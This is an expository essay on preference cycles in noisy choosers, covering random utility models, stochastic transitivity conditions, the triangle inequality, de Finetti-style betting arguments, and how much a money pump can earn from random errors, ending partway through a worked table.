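# Why noisy choosers show preference cycles yet are hard to exploit with money pumps

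## Random choice, preference cycles and the money pump

Someone has a preference cycle when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Standard decision theory rules this out by requiring preferences to be transitive, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The best-known defence of this requirement is the money pump. A trader charges a person with cyclical preferences a fee to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving the person with the original item and less money.

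That argument is about fixed preferences, but people often answer the same question differently when they meet it again, and so do language models that sample their words at random. This noise sometimes produces the choices A over B, B over C and C over A in a chooser who has no cyclical preference, so an observed cycle may be just noise around an ordinary ranking. Whether anyone could make money from it depends on the size of the noise and the cost of trading.

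### The classic money pump

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the earliest example of a money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey; the term itself dates from 1965. Gustafsson (2022) retells the example in *Money-Pump Arguments*, roughly as follows. A professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in rank costs only a little pay, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay across two ranks outweighs the prestige. The dean offers C for A and $20, then B for C and $20, then A for B and $20. The professor accepts every time and ends up with the original contract, $60 poorer, and the dean can then repeat the same trades.

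The pump works only if the professor's preferences form a strict cycle and stay the same from the first swap to the last. A professor who was indifferent between two of the contracts would not pay to exchange them, and one who had a change of mind halfway round would stop paying. Each preference must also be worth more than $20 to the professor. Gustafsson argues that anyone with a strict preference would pay something to act on it, perhaps a tiny amount, so there is always some fee at which the pump works. A tiny fee is enough for a philosophical argument about rationality, but a trader needs one large enough to cover costs.

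For the money pump to work, the professor must also be myopic, treating each offer as if it were the only one. A professor who knows the whole sequence can reason backwards from the last offer, where they would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with A minus the fees, which they like less than C. So this professor takes the first swap, refuses the second and keeps C.

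Gustafsson replies by rearranging the offers. The trader first proposes to end all dealings for a small fee, which would leave the professor with A. If the professor declines, the trader offers B for A, and if the professor declines again, C for A. Reasoning backwards, the professor would take C at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. The opening choice is therefore between B and A minus the fee. The professor prefers A even with the fee, and so pays to keep A, which declining every offer would have done for free.

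So foresight does not always protect someone with a real preference cycle. But the rearranged pump, like the original, only works on a stable cycle, which a noisy chooser may not have. Suppose someone takes C over A only 60% of the time. The trader cannot count on the swap, the same person may swap back a minute later, and a fee makes each acceptance less likely. To work out how much this person could lose, we have to start from the probabilities of their choices.

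### Choice probabilities and two models of noise

Here p(A,B) is the probability that the chooser takes A when offered A and B. The chooser has to take one or the other, so p(B,A) is 1 − p(A,B). *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) points out that the same notation can describe one person who chooses repeatedly or the share of a group that prefers A.

The usual way to account for these probabilities is a random utility model. On each occasion, every option gets a utility drawn from some probability distribution, and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility. The model's predictions depend on which distribution is used.

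In the simplest case there is a single ranking with independent noise. Each option has one fixed utility, and at every choice a fresh random error shifts it up or down. The errors are independent of each other and have the same distribution for every option. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed normally distributed errors in 1927, and the equal-variance version of Thurstone's model fits this description. R. Duncan Luce arrived at a close relative in 1959: give every option a positive weight, and let p(A,B) be A's share of the combined weight of A and B. Statisticians know the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. Written in terms of utilities it becomes the logistic rule:

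p(A,B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/s))

Here u_A and u_B are the fixed utilities and s is the noise scale, the size of the random part of utility. If the utilities are in dollars, so is s. When A and B are worth the same, the rule gives 50%. When A is worth one s more than B, the chooser takes A 73% of the time; at two s the figure is 88%, and at three it is 95%. Only the ratio matters. A $1 difference with an s of $1 produces exactly the same choices as a $100 difference with an s of $100. (Sampling temperature in a language model works in much the same way as s.)

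In a mixture of rankings, the chooser has several complete, transitive rankings, each with its own probability. For each choice, one ranking is drawn at random and the chooser follows it without error. Three options allow six rankings, and p(A,B) is the combined probability of the three that put A above B. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that this model is as general as random utility. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, state the result as follows: choice probabilities come from a distribution over strict rankings if and only if they come from random utilities that never tie.

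A single ranking with independent noise is therefore a special mixture of rankings, since every draw of the errors puts the options in some order. Still, someone who takes A over B 60% of the time may have one settled ranking and make mistakes, or may want A on 60% of occasions and B on the rest. Regenwetter and colleagues find the first explanation hard to believe when choices are close to evenly split, because it means the chooser is wrong nearly half the time. Choices between one pair of options are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, though choices across three pairs sometimes are.

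### Four conditions on choice probabilities

Suppose p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that p(A,C) also be at least 1/2. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C), and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. Strong therefore implies moderate, and moderate implies weak. If p(A,B) is 0.6 and p(B,C) is 0.8, then p(A,C) must be at least 0.5 under the weak condition, 0.6 under the moderate and 0.8 under the strong.

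A single ranking with independent noise satisfies even the strong condition. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so it is at least as wide as either. A wider gap means a higher chance of picking the better option.

Real choosers often violate strong transitivity. He and Natenzon recount an example due to L. J. Savage, in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child immediately picks it over the plain bicycle but still cannot decide between it and the pony. Strong transitivity would require the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony just as reliably as over the plain bicycle. Tversky and Russo measured the same effect in 1969 by asking prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. The inmates were right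 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% of the time when they differed, although the difference in area was the same. A model with identical, independent noise cannot account for the way similarity makes some pairs easier to compare than others.

Moderate transitivity allows choice probabilities to depend on a distance between the options as well as on their utilities. In the model that He and Natenzon study, the chance of choosing A over B rises with the utility difference divided by this distance. As on a map, going directly from A to C is never longer than going by way of B. Their main theorem shows that choice probabilities over a finite set of options have this form if and only if they are moderately transitive. Their version of the condition also excludes one borderline case of equality, which no finite experiment could detect. Thurstone's model with correlated errors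 belongs to this class.

A mixture of rankings need not satisfy any of the three conditions. For example, a chooser might be equally likely to use each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A is above B in two of these rankings, B is above C in two, and A is above C in only one, so the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. This breaks weak transitivity. The result is a majority cycle, in which each option is chosen over the next more than half the time, even though all three rankings are transitive. Political theorists call the same pattern the Condorcet paradox when the rankings come from different voters instead of one chooser's different moods.

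Mixtures do obey a rule of their own. Take the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". No ranking can make all of them true; two is the most it can manage. Averaging over whatever rankings the chooser has, p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) can be at most 2. Replace p(C,A) with 1 − p(A,C) and this becomes the triangle inequality:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1

The 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 chooser just satisfies the triangle inequality, with a sum of exactly 1. A chooser with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, an example from *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011), violates it with a sum of 1.1. Yet this chooser looks far more sensible, and it satisfies weak transitivity, since A usually beats B, B usually beats C and A usually beats C. No mixture of rankings can produce these choices, because if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, A must beat C at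 least 80% of the time. Allowing the rankings to be noisy doesn't help. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows for the similar case 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 that no mixture of choosers fits, even if each chooser is random, so long as each one's choices depend only on where the options lie on a single utility scale.

So neither weak transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other. Moderate transitivity implies both. If p(A,C) is at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C), then p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) is at most the larger of the two, which cannot exceed 1. The table shows four cases.

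| p(A,B), p(B,C), p(A,C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 (logistic rule, options one s apart) | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.85, 0.50, 0.67 (the rectangles) | holds | holds | fails | holds |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | fails | fails | fails | holds |

For up to five options, choice probabilities come from some mixture of rankings if and only if they satisfy all the triangle inequalities. For six or more, further conditions apply, and He and Natenzon give a six-option example that is moderately transitive but fits no mixture.

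Because mixtures are flexible, a failure of strong transitivity is hard to interpret when the data come from many people. In an experiment that Si reanalyses, subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time, where strong transitivity requires at least 84%. The last figure may be low because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But a population in which each person had a fixed ranking would give the same three figures if 58% ranked KitKat first and fruit last, 39% ranked fruit first (most of them with KitKat second), and 3% ranked KitKat first and fruit second.

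Researchers disagree about whether a person who behaves like a mixture of transitive rankings counts as rational. Regenwetter and colleagues consider a person's preferences transitive if every choice follows some transitive ranking, and they recommend dropping weak stochastic transitivity as a test of individual preference. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) imagine a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to speak as a staunch republican or a committed socialist on the same issues, and they doubt that anyone would call this rational. They also found that 4 of 26 subjects who chose repeatedly between gambles violated weak stochastic transitivity but still fit a random utility model. Both sides have a point, but Regenwetter and colleagues are judging each choice, while Ok and Tserenjigmid are judging the person over time. Whether or not the chooser counts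 as rational, a bookmaker who cannot tell which ranking applies on a given day can use only the choice probabilities.

### How often noise alone produces a cycle

Many studies ask about each pair only once. With three options, there are eight possible sets of answers. Six of them agree with some ranking, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A chooser who flips a coin for every pair is equally likely to give any of the eight, and so produces a cycle 25% of the time.

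A chooser with a real ranking produces cycles less often, but not rarely. Under the logistic rule, suppose A is worth one s more than B, and B one s more than C. The chance of choosing A over B is 0.731, B over C also 0.731, and C over A 0.119, so the chance of this cycle is their product, 0.0637. The reverse cycle needs B over A (0.269), C over B (0.269) and A over C (0.881), which also gives 0.0637. About 12.7% of single passes through the three pairs therefore end in a cycle, even though the underlying ranking never changes. The figure is 20.8% when neighbouring options are half an s apart, and 2.8% when they are two s apart.

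All of this assumes that the errors are drawn anew for each question. If the same draw applied to all three questions, the answers would follow a single ranking and could not cycle. Experimenters who ask the same person repeatedly usually put unrelated questions in between, partly to make it plausible that the errors are independent.

Under the logistic rule, the two directions of a cycle are equally likely, whatever the utilities. The odds of A over B are exp((u_A − u_B)/s), so when the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are multiplied, the utilities cancel and the product is exactly 1. Luce proved that, provided no probability is zero, this property is equivalent to the logistic rule, so other kinds of noise need not have it. For example, with normal errors, and neighbouring options far enough apart that the better one wins 84% of the time, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has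 a probability of about 1.6%, and its reverse about 2.5%.

Mixtures of rankings can be far more lopsided. If the 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 chooser draws a new ranking for each question, the cycle that follows the majority choices turns up 8 times in 27 and its reverse once in 27. The total, one third, is higher than a coin-flipper's and is the most that any mixture with independent draws can reach. Lopsidedness is therefore a poor test of intransitive preference. Researchers in several experiments have taken a surplus of cycles in one direction as support for a theory of cyclical preference, assuming that noise would produce cycles equally often in both directions. A surplus is evidence against the logistic rule, but Regenwetter and colleagues are right that it is not evidence against transitive preference as such.

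A low count of cycles is not much more informative, because it does not show that the chooser has a fixed ranking and makes occasional mistakes. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) found that random ways of choosing among three options produce transitive choices with fairly high probability. Even the coin-flipper's choices are transitive three times out of four. Using more options helps, because a smaller share of the possible answer patterns is then consistent with a ranking: 6 of 8 with three options, 24 of 64 with four and 120 of 1,024 with five. A coin-flipper therefore produces at least one cycle 62.5% of the time with four options and 88% of the time with five.

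More options also make the number of cycles harder to interpret. Regenwetter and colleagues describe two choosers who rank 102 options in numerical order, higher numbers first, except that each reverses one pair. The one who chooses option 0 over option 2 shows one cycle, while the one who chooses option 0 over option 101 shows 100. The count also doesn't measure money lost, since multiplying every utility and s by ten leaves the choices unchanged but makes each mistake ten times as expensive.

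Asking about each pair several times and taking the majority answer removes much of the noise, but only if the chooser has an underlying ranking. With five questions per pair, the logistic chooser whose options lie one s apart shows a cycle in the majority answers about 2.6% of the time, down from 12.7% with one question per pair. The coin-flipper stays at 25% for any odd number of questions, because the majority of an odd number of fair coin flips is equally likely to be heads or tails.

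## An adviser with three offices: consistent rankings that add up to a cycle

Jim, a graduate student, meets his dissertation adviser three times a week. Each time, he offers her two of three places on campus, the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C), and she picks one. After 30 weeks he has offered each pair 30 times, and she has chosen A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times. Jim starts to doubt her rationality and thinks about switching to the adviser of another student, Bob. Bob's adviser chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time.

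Regenwetter and colleagues open *Transitivity of Preferences* with this story and say Jim has it backwards. Jim's adviser follows a simple rule that gives her a proper ranking every day, while no rule of that kind could produce the choices of Bob's adviser.

### The place nearest the classroom

Jim's adviser teaches in a different building each day and picks whichever place is closer to it.

| Day | Classroom | Nearest to farthest | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
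|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | engineering building, next to A | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | next to B | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | mathematics building, across the street from C | C, A, B | A | C | C |

On two days out of three A is closer than B, on two B is closer than C, and on two C is closer than A. If Jim offers each pair ten times on each day, he gets the tallies that worried him. If he had offered the choice between A and C mostly on Mondays, A would have won that comparison and the cycle would have disappeared. The cycle also depends on the layout of the campus. If the three places stood along one straight street, the middle one could never be the farthest away, but here each place is the farthest on one day.

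This is the paradox that Condorcet described for elections in 1785, with weekdays in place of voters. The cycle is a problem for an electorate because the voters have to settle on one winner. Jim's adviser only has to choose a place for today's meeting, and each day's ranking has a top choice. The cycle exists only in Jim's tally, which combines answers from different days.

Regenwetter and colleagues use the example to criticize the common practice in psychology of treating the option a person picks most often as the one the person prefers. This practice in effect takes a majority vote across the person's moods. The same problem arises with groups, since the majority answers in an experiment can match a cyclical decision rule perfectly even if no participant follows it.

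There is a limit to how strong a cycle transitive rankings can produce. Border (2007), in *Introductory notes on stochastic rationality*, finds that when each of three options beats the next with the same probability, some mixture of rankings fits if and only if that probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3. At 1/2, all six rankings can be equally likely. At 2/3, only the three rankings of Jim's adviser remain, at one third each. At 3/4, no mixture fits, because the three probabilities would add up to 2.25 and a mixture allows at most 2. Jim's adviser therefore has the strongest equal-probability cycle possible for a person whose ranking is transitive every day.

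### A bet against Bob

Bob's adviser can't also be walking to the nearest place, because his frequencies break the triangle inequality. If his choices came from any mixture of rankings, he would take A over C at least 80% of the time, but he does so less often. Regenwetter and colleagues note that no teaching location, even one in the air, could produce these figures.

The same contradiction can cost Bob money. Suppose he still believes the nearest-place explanation and will buy tickets on tomorrow's distances at prices equal to his adviser's choice frequencies. A ticket marked "A over B" pays $1 if A turns out to be closer than B, and Bob will pay $0.90 for it. He will also pay $0.90 for "B over C" and $0.30 for "C over A". A bookmaker who knows nothing about the timetable can sell him one of each for $2.10. Wherever the class meets tomorrow, at most two of the tickets can pay, because A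 can't be closer than B, B closer than C, and C closer than A all at once. Bob gets back at most $2, so he loses at least 10 cents.

The same trade earns the bookmaker nothing from Jim, who prices the three tickets at 2/3 of a dollar each. Together they cost $2, and exactly two of them pay $1 on each of his adviser's three days. Trading the opposite tickets also breaks even, since "B over A", "C over B" and "A over C" cost $1 together and exactly one pays. Whatever the bookmaker buys and sells at these prices, the profits on Monday, Wednesday and Friday average zero, so they can't all be positive.

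In a laboratory nobody sees the classrooms, so a researcher who assumes that hidden ones exist can explain away any majority cycle up to the strength of the one Jim found. But the assumption also rules out other patterns of choice, as Bob's adviser shows. With three options, mixtures of rankings rule out one third of all possible combinations of the three choice probabilities, while weak stochastic transitivity rules out only a quarter. The hidden-classroom account is therefore the stricter of the two, though they exclude different combinations.

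### Choice frequencies as ticket prices

Bob's loss illustrates a betting theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. The theorem concerns someone who quotes prices for tickets on various events and agrees to buy or sell at those prices. As Andrews (2026) restates it in *Revealed Rationality*, the prices are consistent with some probability distribution if and only if no combination of trades guarantees this person a loss. Andrews proposes using the largest guaranteed loss per dollar staked to check language models' probability estimates. For Bob it is 10 cents on three $1 tickets, or about 3.3 cents per dollar.

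Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found the corresponding condition for random choice, the axiom of revealed stochastic preference. In Border's simple version, the probabilities of any list of choices, such as "A from A and B", with repeats allowed, must add up to no more than the largest number of choices on the list that a single ranking would make. If each choice is a ticket priced at its probability, the total is the price of the list and the largest number is the most it can pay, so the axiom forbids any set of tickets that is certain to pay less than its price. McFadden and Richter proved that choice probabilities come from a mixture of rankings if and only if they satisfy the axiom. The result covers menus of any size, not only pairs.

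One half of the proof is short. If the probabilities come from a mixture, the cost of the list is an average of what it pays under the different rankings, so it cannot exceed the maximum payout. The other half treats each ranking as a point in space, with a coordinate of 1 for every choice that agrees with the ranking and 0 for every choice that doesn't. Mixtures of rankings fill the solid whose corners are these points. If someone's choice probabilities lie outside the solid, a flat surface separates them from it, and the slope of that surface gives the number of each ticket to trade. Two steps turn these numbers into a list of the kind that Border describes. The bookmaker scales everything up so that fractions become whole tickets, and replaces any trade in the wrong direction on "A over B" with a trade in the right direction on "B over A". The replacement works because exactly one of those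 two tickets pays $1 and their prices add up to $1. Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, gives the whole argument in one paragraph.

In the 1990s, S. A. Clark made the link with de Finetti explicit with an axiom called coherency, which is also equivalent to random utility. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"*, object that coherency is hard to interpret as a statement about behaviour and hard to test in an experiment. The tickets partly answer the first objection. There are infinitely many possible lists to test, but Border points out that a computer can instead use standard linear programming to search directly for a mixture that fits.

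The axiom also covers choosers who never vary. The professor with three contracts picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time, so the three tickets cost $3 and pay at most $2. Border shows that for such choosers the axiom reduces to the older strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids cycles of choices. The professor and Bob's adviser both violate the axiom, the professor by a dollar and the adviser by 10 cents.

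Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, proves that the largest sure gain equals the distance between the chooser's probabilities and the nearest mixture of rankings, provided the bookmaker can trade at most one ticket of each kind. The distance is the sum of the changes needed in the individual probabilities. For Bob's adviser, lowering the frequency of C over A from 30% to 20% is enough, and this change of 0.1 matches the sure gain of 10 cents. (The ranking A-B-C on 80% of days, with B-C-A and C-A-B on 10% each, then gives the right frequencies.) For the professor, the distance is 1. A small sure gain therefore means that a random utility model is nearly, but not exactly, right.

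The nearest mixture can be hard to find. Nascimento borrows an example from McFadden and Richter in which someone chooses at random among four numbered options. All the options on a menu are equally likely, except that on menus of three the lowest-numbered option gets 40% and the other two get 30% each. No mixture of rankings can produce these probabilities. Option 1 would have to beat both 2 and 3 on 40% of occasions, both 2 and 4 on 40%, and all three on 25%. It would then beat 2 and at least one other option 55% of the time, which is impossible because it beats 2 only 50% of the time. The obvious comparison is with someone who chooses evenly from every menu, which gives differences that add up to 8/15. A mixture of fourteen of the 24 possible rankings, with unequal weights, reduces the total to 1/10.

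### Charging Jim's adviser for swaps

A bookmaker might still be able to make money from Jim's adviser. All the tickets in a bet pay out according to one day's ranking, but a bookmaker can offer swaps on different days. Choices based on different rankings can then form a cycle, even though none of the three rankings produces one by itself.

Suppose she holds a booking for A, and a bookmaker offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, repeating each offer until she accepts. Each swap carries a fee too small to affect her answer. The bookmaker comes on randomly chosen teaching days and makes one offer per day, which she answers by that day's distances. She accepts each offer with probability 2/3, so each swap takes 1.5 offers on average and the full circuit takes 4.5. She ends up with her booking for A again and has paid three fees, or two thirds of a fee per offer on average, before the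 bookmaker's costs. In about 30% of circuits (8 in 27), she accepts all three offers the first time.

Given the same offers, with a fresh draw for each, Bob's adviser would take about 5.6 offers to complete the circuit. He readily trades C for B and B for A, but trades A for C only 30% of the time. Jim's adviser therefore pays swap fees faster than Bob's, even though only the choices of Bob's adviser give a ticket seller a sure profit. That sure profit depends on whether a set of rankings could produce the choices, while the income from swaps depends on how often the chooser accepts.

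It also depends on how long each ranking lasts. Suppose the bookmaker makes all the offers on a single day, again starting from A. On a Monday she refuses C and pays nothing. On a Friday she accepts C and then refuses B, paying one fee. On a Wednesday she accepts C, accepts B and refuses A, paying two. The average over the three days is one fee. Every swap moves her up that day's ranking, so she can pay at most two fees with three options, and at most nine with ten. Once she holds her favourite, the bookmaker can't collect another fee until the ranking changes.

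Jim's tally is the same in both cases. Someone who knows only that each choice has a probability of 2/3 can't tell whether the next offer will be judged by a new ranking or the old one. A money pump earns a steady income if the ranking is new each time, but at most two fees if it stays the same.

### Memory and the order of questions

People can also fall in between, remembering part of their last comparison and starting afresh on the rest. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, calculated the highest possible chance of a cycle for several such procedures when a person compares three options in pairs.

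| How the person compares the options | Highest chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| Draws a new ranking for each comparison | 1/3 |
| Draws a new sample from each of two lotteries and picks the higher | 8/27 |
| Does the same, but remembers the last sample from the lottery just compared | 1/4 |
| Remembers in this way, while a helper picks the best order for two-outcome lotteries | 1/16 |
| Remembers in this way, while a helper sees the first result before picking the next pair of two-outcome lotteries | 0 |

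Jim's adviser reaches the one-third limit if Jim asks about each pair once, on separate randomly chosen days. The proof uses the same fact as the ticket bet, that every ranking agrees with at least one and at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The three probabilities therefore add up to something between 1 and 2. For a given total, a cycle is most likely when the three probabilities are equal, and its chance is highest when the total is 1 or 2. The adviser's probabilities are each 2/3, for a total of 2. Rubinstein and Segal also show that only her three rankings, equally weighted, can produce one particular cycle as often as 8 times in 27.

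The second procedure in the table is for options with uncertain payoffs. Suppose A pays 4 a third of the time and otherwise 1, B pays 3 two thirds of the time and otherwise 0, and C always pays 2. Someone who compares two options by imagining one outcome of each and choosing the higher will pick A over B with probability 5/9, B over C with probability 2/3, and C over A with probability 2/3. Nontransitive dice, a set in which each die usually beats the next, work on the same principle. The three choices form a cycle 8 times in 27, slightly less often than for Jim's adviser.

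Independent samples cannot reproduce her choices exactly. Rubinstein and Segal cite a proof that when three independent random quantities tend to beat one another in a circle, the smallest of the three winning probabilities is at most about 0.618. Hers are all 0.667, which is possible because a single classroom determines all three distances, so her random utilities are correlated.

The limit falls to 1/4 if the person remembers the last sample. They compare A with B, reuse the sample of B when comparing B with C, then reuse the sample of C when comparing C with a fresh sample of A. A cycle requires one sample of A to be above the remembered value of B and the other to be below it. If each sample of A has chance q of being above that value, the chance that the two fall on opposite sides in the right order is q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4.

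The order of comparisons also starts to matter here. If A pays 3 or 0 with equal chances, B always pays 2 and C always pays 1, then starting with A and B gives a cycle a quarter of the time, while starting with B and C never does. Rubinstein and Segal imagine a helper who chooses the order to keep the person out of cycles. In their numerical results for lotteries with up to three outcomes, a helper who fixes the order in advance can keep the chance of a cycle to at most about 9%, and one who can react to the first comparison can keep it to at most 1/32. They contrast this helper with a bookmaker, who would choose the order to produce cycles.

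### When a fee is a loss

A bookmaker who knew the timetable could do better than one who comes at random. On Wednesday, the bookmaker would offer Jim's adviser B for her booking at A, on Friday C for B, and on Monday A for C. Each offer is for the place nearest her classroom that day, so she accepts every time, and the three offers complete the circuit every week. A bookmaker who knew only her choice frequencies would think this the worst direction, because over all days she accepts each of these swaps just 1/3 of the time.

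The adviser's trades resemble the professor's trades with the dean in that she ends each week with the booking she started with, minus three fees, and the trades can go on for as long as she teaches. But the adviser held a meeting after every swap, and each swap shortened her walk to it. If the shorter walk was worth more to her than the fee, she gained from the trade.

Gustafsson would not count this as a money pump. In his arguments, the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, and the victim pays for something that was available for free. Jim's adviser could have had a booking for A every day for free, with a long walk on Wednesdays and a shorter but still unwelcome one on Fridays, but she paid for something else. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes the victim of a pump as financially worse off "and better off in no respect",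 whereas the adviser is better off in one respect because her walks are shorter.

She still pays fees because her rankings change. A colleague who taught next to A all week would keep the same booking and pay nothing. But her rankings change because she teaches in three buildings, so it would be odd to call paying the fees irrational.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* uses shirts to distinguish paying for something you want from being money-pumped. Someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays pays $1 to swap every Saturday and every Monday. This person is paying to wear the shirt they like. Now suppose they hold a ticket for a red shirt next Monday, trade it for a yellow-shirt ticket, trade that for a green-shirt ticket, and pay $1 to get the red-shirt ticket back. All the tickets are for the same Monday and nobody has worn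 a shirt in the meantime, so they have paid $1 to end up where they started.

The post's author objects that if outcomes are described this way, as whole histories of the world, then someone who pays to go round A, B and C for ever may just like histories of that sort, and a money pump could show hardly any behaviour to be irrational. The commenter accepts that the argument must also assume that the trades themselves don't change what the person wants. That seems right for most people and most goods. Few people, for example, want a red-shirt ticket more because they have just given one away.

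The same test works for Jim's adviser. Suppose every offer concerns next Wednesday's meeting. If she thinks about where she will be teaching that day, she ranks the offices B, C, A whenever the bookmaker calls, and she pays at most two fees. If she instead goes by the building she is in when each offer comes, the bookmaker can take her through the full cycle before Wednesday, and she will have paid three fees for the booking she already had. Her daily rankings are transitive in both cases, but in the second they have nothing to do with the meeting she is paying for. The same is true of someone whose ranking shifts at random between offers, with no chance to use anything in between.

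## A noisy trader offered a circle of swaps: what a bookmaker can expect to earn

Unlike Jim's adviser, a noisy trader has no reason for her changes of mind. She puts a fixed value on each of three items, so her ranking never changes, but she makes a fresh error every time someone offers her a swap. A bookmaker offers her the items in a circle and charges a fee f for each swap she accepts. Each offer costs the bookmaker c, in time or postage, whether or not she accepts it.

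No experiment lies behind this trader. Unless a source is named, the figures below are calculations from the logistic rule. Let g be her net gain from a swap, meaning the value of the new item minus the value of the old one minus the fee. She accepts with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/s))

where s is the noise scale.

### From acceptance to profit

The bookmaker repeats each offer until she accepts. Since her errors are fresh each time, a swap she accepts with probability p takes 1/p offers on average. A full circuit brings in 3f, so over many circuits the profit per offer is

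3f/(1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃) − c

The simplest case is three items that the trader values equally, such as mugs in different colours. Each swap costs her exactly the fee, f, and the bookmaker earns an average of f/(1 + exp(f/s)) per offer before costs. With s at $1, different fees give the following average earnings.

| Fee | Chance that she accepts | Income per offer |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 47.5% | 4.8 cents |
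| $0.50 | 37.8% | 18.9 cents |
| $1.00 | 26.9% | 26.9 cents |
| $1.28 | 21.8% | 27.8 cents |
| $2.00 | 11.9% | 23.8 cents |
| $4.00 | 1.8% | 7.2 cents |

A low fee brings in little per trade, and a high fee makes the trader's errors too rare. With x = f/s, the bookmaker's expected income per offer, in units of s, is x/(1 + eˣ). This is highest when (x − 1)eˣ = 1, which gives x ≈ 1.278. At that point the income equals x − 1, so the bookmaker earns about 0.278s per offer on average.

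### Why noise costs at most 0.278s per offer

The same limit holds when the items differ in value. Add the value of whatever the trader is holding to the money she has left. An accepted swap changes this total by g and a refused one leaves it alone, so her expected loss per offer is

−g/(1 + exp(−g/s))

Only g matters here, because paying $1.28 to swap for an equally good mug leaves her as badly off as a free swap for something worth $1.28 less. Her expected loss therefore has the same maximum, 0.278s, which the bookmaker reaches by setting the fee 1.278s above her gain in value. If the fee is less than her gain, she comes out ahead on average.

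The bookmaker's income from fees equals the trader's total loss plus any rise in the value of what she holds. That rise can't exceed the difference in value between the best and worst items, so its average per offer approaches zero as the number of offers grows. In the long run, the bookmaker can't average more than 0.278s per offer, even by varying the items, order and fees in response to her earlier answers. If c is higher than that, every pump that relies on noise alone loses money in the long run.

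*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) connects income and waste in the same way for consumers who buy varying amounts at varying prices. In the long run, the most a money pump can take from such a consumer per period equals the consumer's average wasted utility, measured with the utility function that minimizes it.

The number 0.278 also appears in machine learning. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) proves a limit on the reward a program gives up when it picks actions by the logistic rule instead of always taking the best one. The limit is 0.278s with two options, 0.463s with three and 1.10s with ten. So a bookmaker who offers nine bad swaps at once can earn more per offer than one who offers a single swap. At the most profitable fee, $2.10 when s is $1, the trader would accept one of the nine 52% of the time. That rate is implausible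 if the nine swaps are much alike, because the calculation assumes each has an independent error.

### Selling her nothing

The bookmaker can earn as much without a circle of swaps. If the bookmaker asks the trader to pay $1.28 for nothing, her net gain from agreeing is −$1.28, and under the logistic rule she agrees 22% of the time. The bookmaker still earns an average of 27.8 cents per offer, with no items to store and no cycle in anyone's choices.

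Few people would fall for this, which points to a weakness in the rule. People make fewer errors when options are easy to compare, as the child did with the two bicycles, and it is easy to see that having $1.28 is better than not having it. A bookmaker does better by offering swaps between items that are hard to compare, which is one way to disguise a request for money.

Monroe (2018), in *Stochastic Models in Experimental Economics*, describes a disguised money pump with only two steps. A lottery ticket pays 10 or 100 with equal chances, and the subject values it at its average payout, 55. An experimenter offers to sell the ticket for 55.50 and, if the subject buys it, offers to buy it back for 54.50. Beth, one of Monroe's imaginary subjects, follows the logistic rule with a noise scale of 1.35. She mistakenly accepts each offer 40.8% of the time, so in about one attempt in six (16.7%) she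 makes both trades and loses one unit of money.

Monroe chose these prices for illustration, and they are too close together to maximise the experimenter's income. Beth loses about 0.20 per offer at them, while the maximum for her noise scale is 0.38. The experimenter would reach that maximum by selling the ticket at about 56.73 and buying it back at about 53.27.

### A postcard, a pen and a mug

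Suppose the trader's s is $1, and she values a postcard at $0, a pen at $2 and a mug at $4. The bookmaker can offer her swaps from postcard to pen to mug and back to postcard, or in the reverse order.

| Circle | Fee | Offers per circuit | Income per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcard, pen, mug, postcard | $1.02 for every swap | 155 | 2.0 cents |
| Mug, pen, postcard, mug | $1.07 for every swap | 46 | 7.0 cents |
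| Either direction | a separate price for each swap | 14 | 27.8 cents |

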